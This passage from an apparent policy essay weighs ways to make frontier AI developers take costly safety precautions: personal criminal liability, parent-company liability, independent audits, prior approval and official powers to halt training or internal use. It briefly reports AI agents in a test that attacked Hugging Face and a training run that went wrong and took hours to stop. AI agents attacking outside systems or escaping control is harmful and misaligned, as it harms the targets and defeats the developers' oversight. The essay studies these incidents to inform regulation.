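Managers can lose their jobs and their shares in a disaster, but the company's other losses fall on other people. Making managers pay damages personally would add very little, because even a billionaire could pay only a tiny fraction of $5 trillion in damages. The company could also undo the penalty by paying it for them or raising their salaries.

Criminal liability can deter people who have nothing more to lose financially, because no one else can serve a prison sentence for them. Shavell lists it as one remedy for judgment-proofness, but warns that imprisoning people is expensive for society. A law would also have to punish the skipped test or false report rather than the disaster, because after a bad enough disaster there may be no court to hold a trial.

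The main objection is that managers might protect themselves by learning less about dangers. If knowing about a danger can send a chief executive to prison, she has a reason not to read the safety team's report. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, which found that people followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge." Personal certification, like the one the FTC required from Zuckerberg, partly solves this because a manager who must sign a statement has to ask whether it is true. Criminal liability could also drive cautious people out of these jobs and leave them to people less worried about prison.

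A government could also make a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes. SpaceX, for example, has more to lose than its subsidiary xAI. Shavell expects this liability to help when the parent can control the subsidiary, but it only raises the limit on how much the business can lose.

### Letting someone else check

Independent audits, like those Illinois will require, address hidden carelessness. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose makers must document their work so that authorities can check it. The researchers want outside checks to begin at the earliest stages of development, which would cover models that the developer uses only internally.

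An audit doesn't change the sums in the first example, however. An honest auditor could report that the company had considered the $2 billion precaution and declined it for sound financial reasons. The audit gives the company a new reason to act only if an insurer, customer, court or regulator uses the report. Audits would help insurers most, because they could let an insurer see how careful the company is, which accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

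The main objection is that auditors may check paperwork rather than assess danger. Balsa complains that companies doing privacy assessments can choose their own scales and decide what counts as part of the system, which makes the assessments very difficult to audit. The operator of a website that hosts a tracking cookie may judge the site's own contribution harmless and ignore what advertisers learn by combining data from thousands of sites. Similarly, a developer could truthfully tell its auditor that a model gives only a little help with each step of making a weapon, without considering how much that help adds up to across all the steps.

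### Taking the decision away from the company

Liability lets the company decide whether the precaution is worth its price, but approval before release takes that decision away. If officials require the precaution, the developer has to spend $2 billion or give up selling the model, regardless of how much it owns or whether victims could trace the harm. Shavell recommends this kind of rule as an immediate answer to weak incentives for care, provided the authority knows what to require.

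But the company still won't bear the full cost of the danger that remains after it follows the rule. Suppose the model creates $4 billion a year in value, all of it profit to the developer before safety costs. The developer spends $2 billion on the precaution and expects to lose $1 billion from the remaining danger, so it comes out $1 billion ahead. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, so after the same $2 billion precaution it ends up $3 billion worse off. An official who checks only whether the developer took the precaution would approve a model that should not be released.

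An official could refuse to approve an AI system, but would need to judge its benefits and remaining danger as well as its safeguards. The main objection to prior approval is that officials would have to make these judgements, the hardest in the field, with fewer experts than the companies have. They may also err towards refusal, since the public will blame them for a disaster but won't notice a useful medicine that arrives a year late.

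Release may also be too late to intervene. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and a rule about selling models wouldn't have stopped them. This is the argument for giving officials authority to stop training, testing or internal use, which would deal more directly than any remedy above with a model that becomes dangerous inside the company. Florida's attorney general asked a court for something similar.

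The main difficulty is knowing when to use such a power. Even with its own monitoring, OpenAI took hours to stop the training run that went wrong in September, and an official outside the company would probably have taken longer. A government could put inspectors inside the company or require it to stop automatically when certain alarms go off. Either would produce false alarms, which are expensive and help foreign rivals that don't have to stop.

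Officials' power to stop a developer's work may matter even if they seldom use it. Trout says that the nuclear industry's self-policing relied on a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's licence, and on a constant threat of stricter rules. A developer that expects an official to shut down a dangerous training run has a reason to stop the run first and keep control of how it restarts. The threat works partly through a business channel, but its strength doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the harm.

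### Managers who care about more than money

These calculations all assume that a company cares only about its own financial losses, but the people who run frontier developers care about other things too. Several have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which would include them and their children. Trout criticises the standard model of judgment-proofness for counting only the money a company has now and leaving out its future profits and anything its managers value for non-financial reasons.

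A manager with a conscience might take the $2 billion precaution even though it loses the company $1 billion a year. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to do this without asking other shareholders. If somebody at OpenAI was worried, that would also help explain why the company held back a model merely because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous.

Fear for one's own life is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a manager who would die in a catastrophe bears only a small part of the harm if billions of other people could die too. He may also think that a less careful rival will build the same model if he doesn't, in which case he could speed up out of both fear and conscience.

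Staff pressure can work in either direction too. California law makes it easy for employees to join a competitor, so a threat to leave is credible. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 employees who wanted him back threatened to quit.

When staff threaten to leave because their company has broken a safety law, the company could lose people it needs, which is part of the reputation channel, but no business channel is involved if a manager listens to them because she thinks they are right. The difference matters to lawmakers because they can increase a fine or require insurance, but they can't decide how much a chief executive worries about strangers. Her successor may not share her concern.
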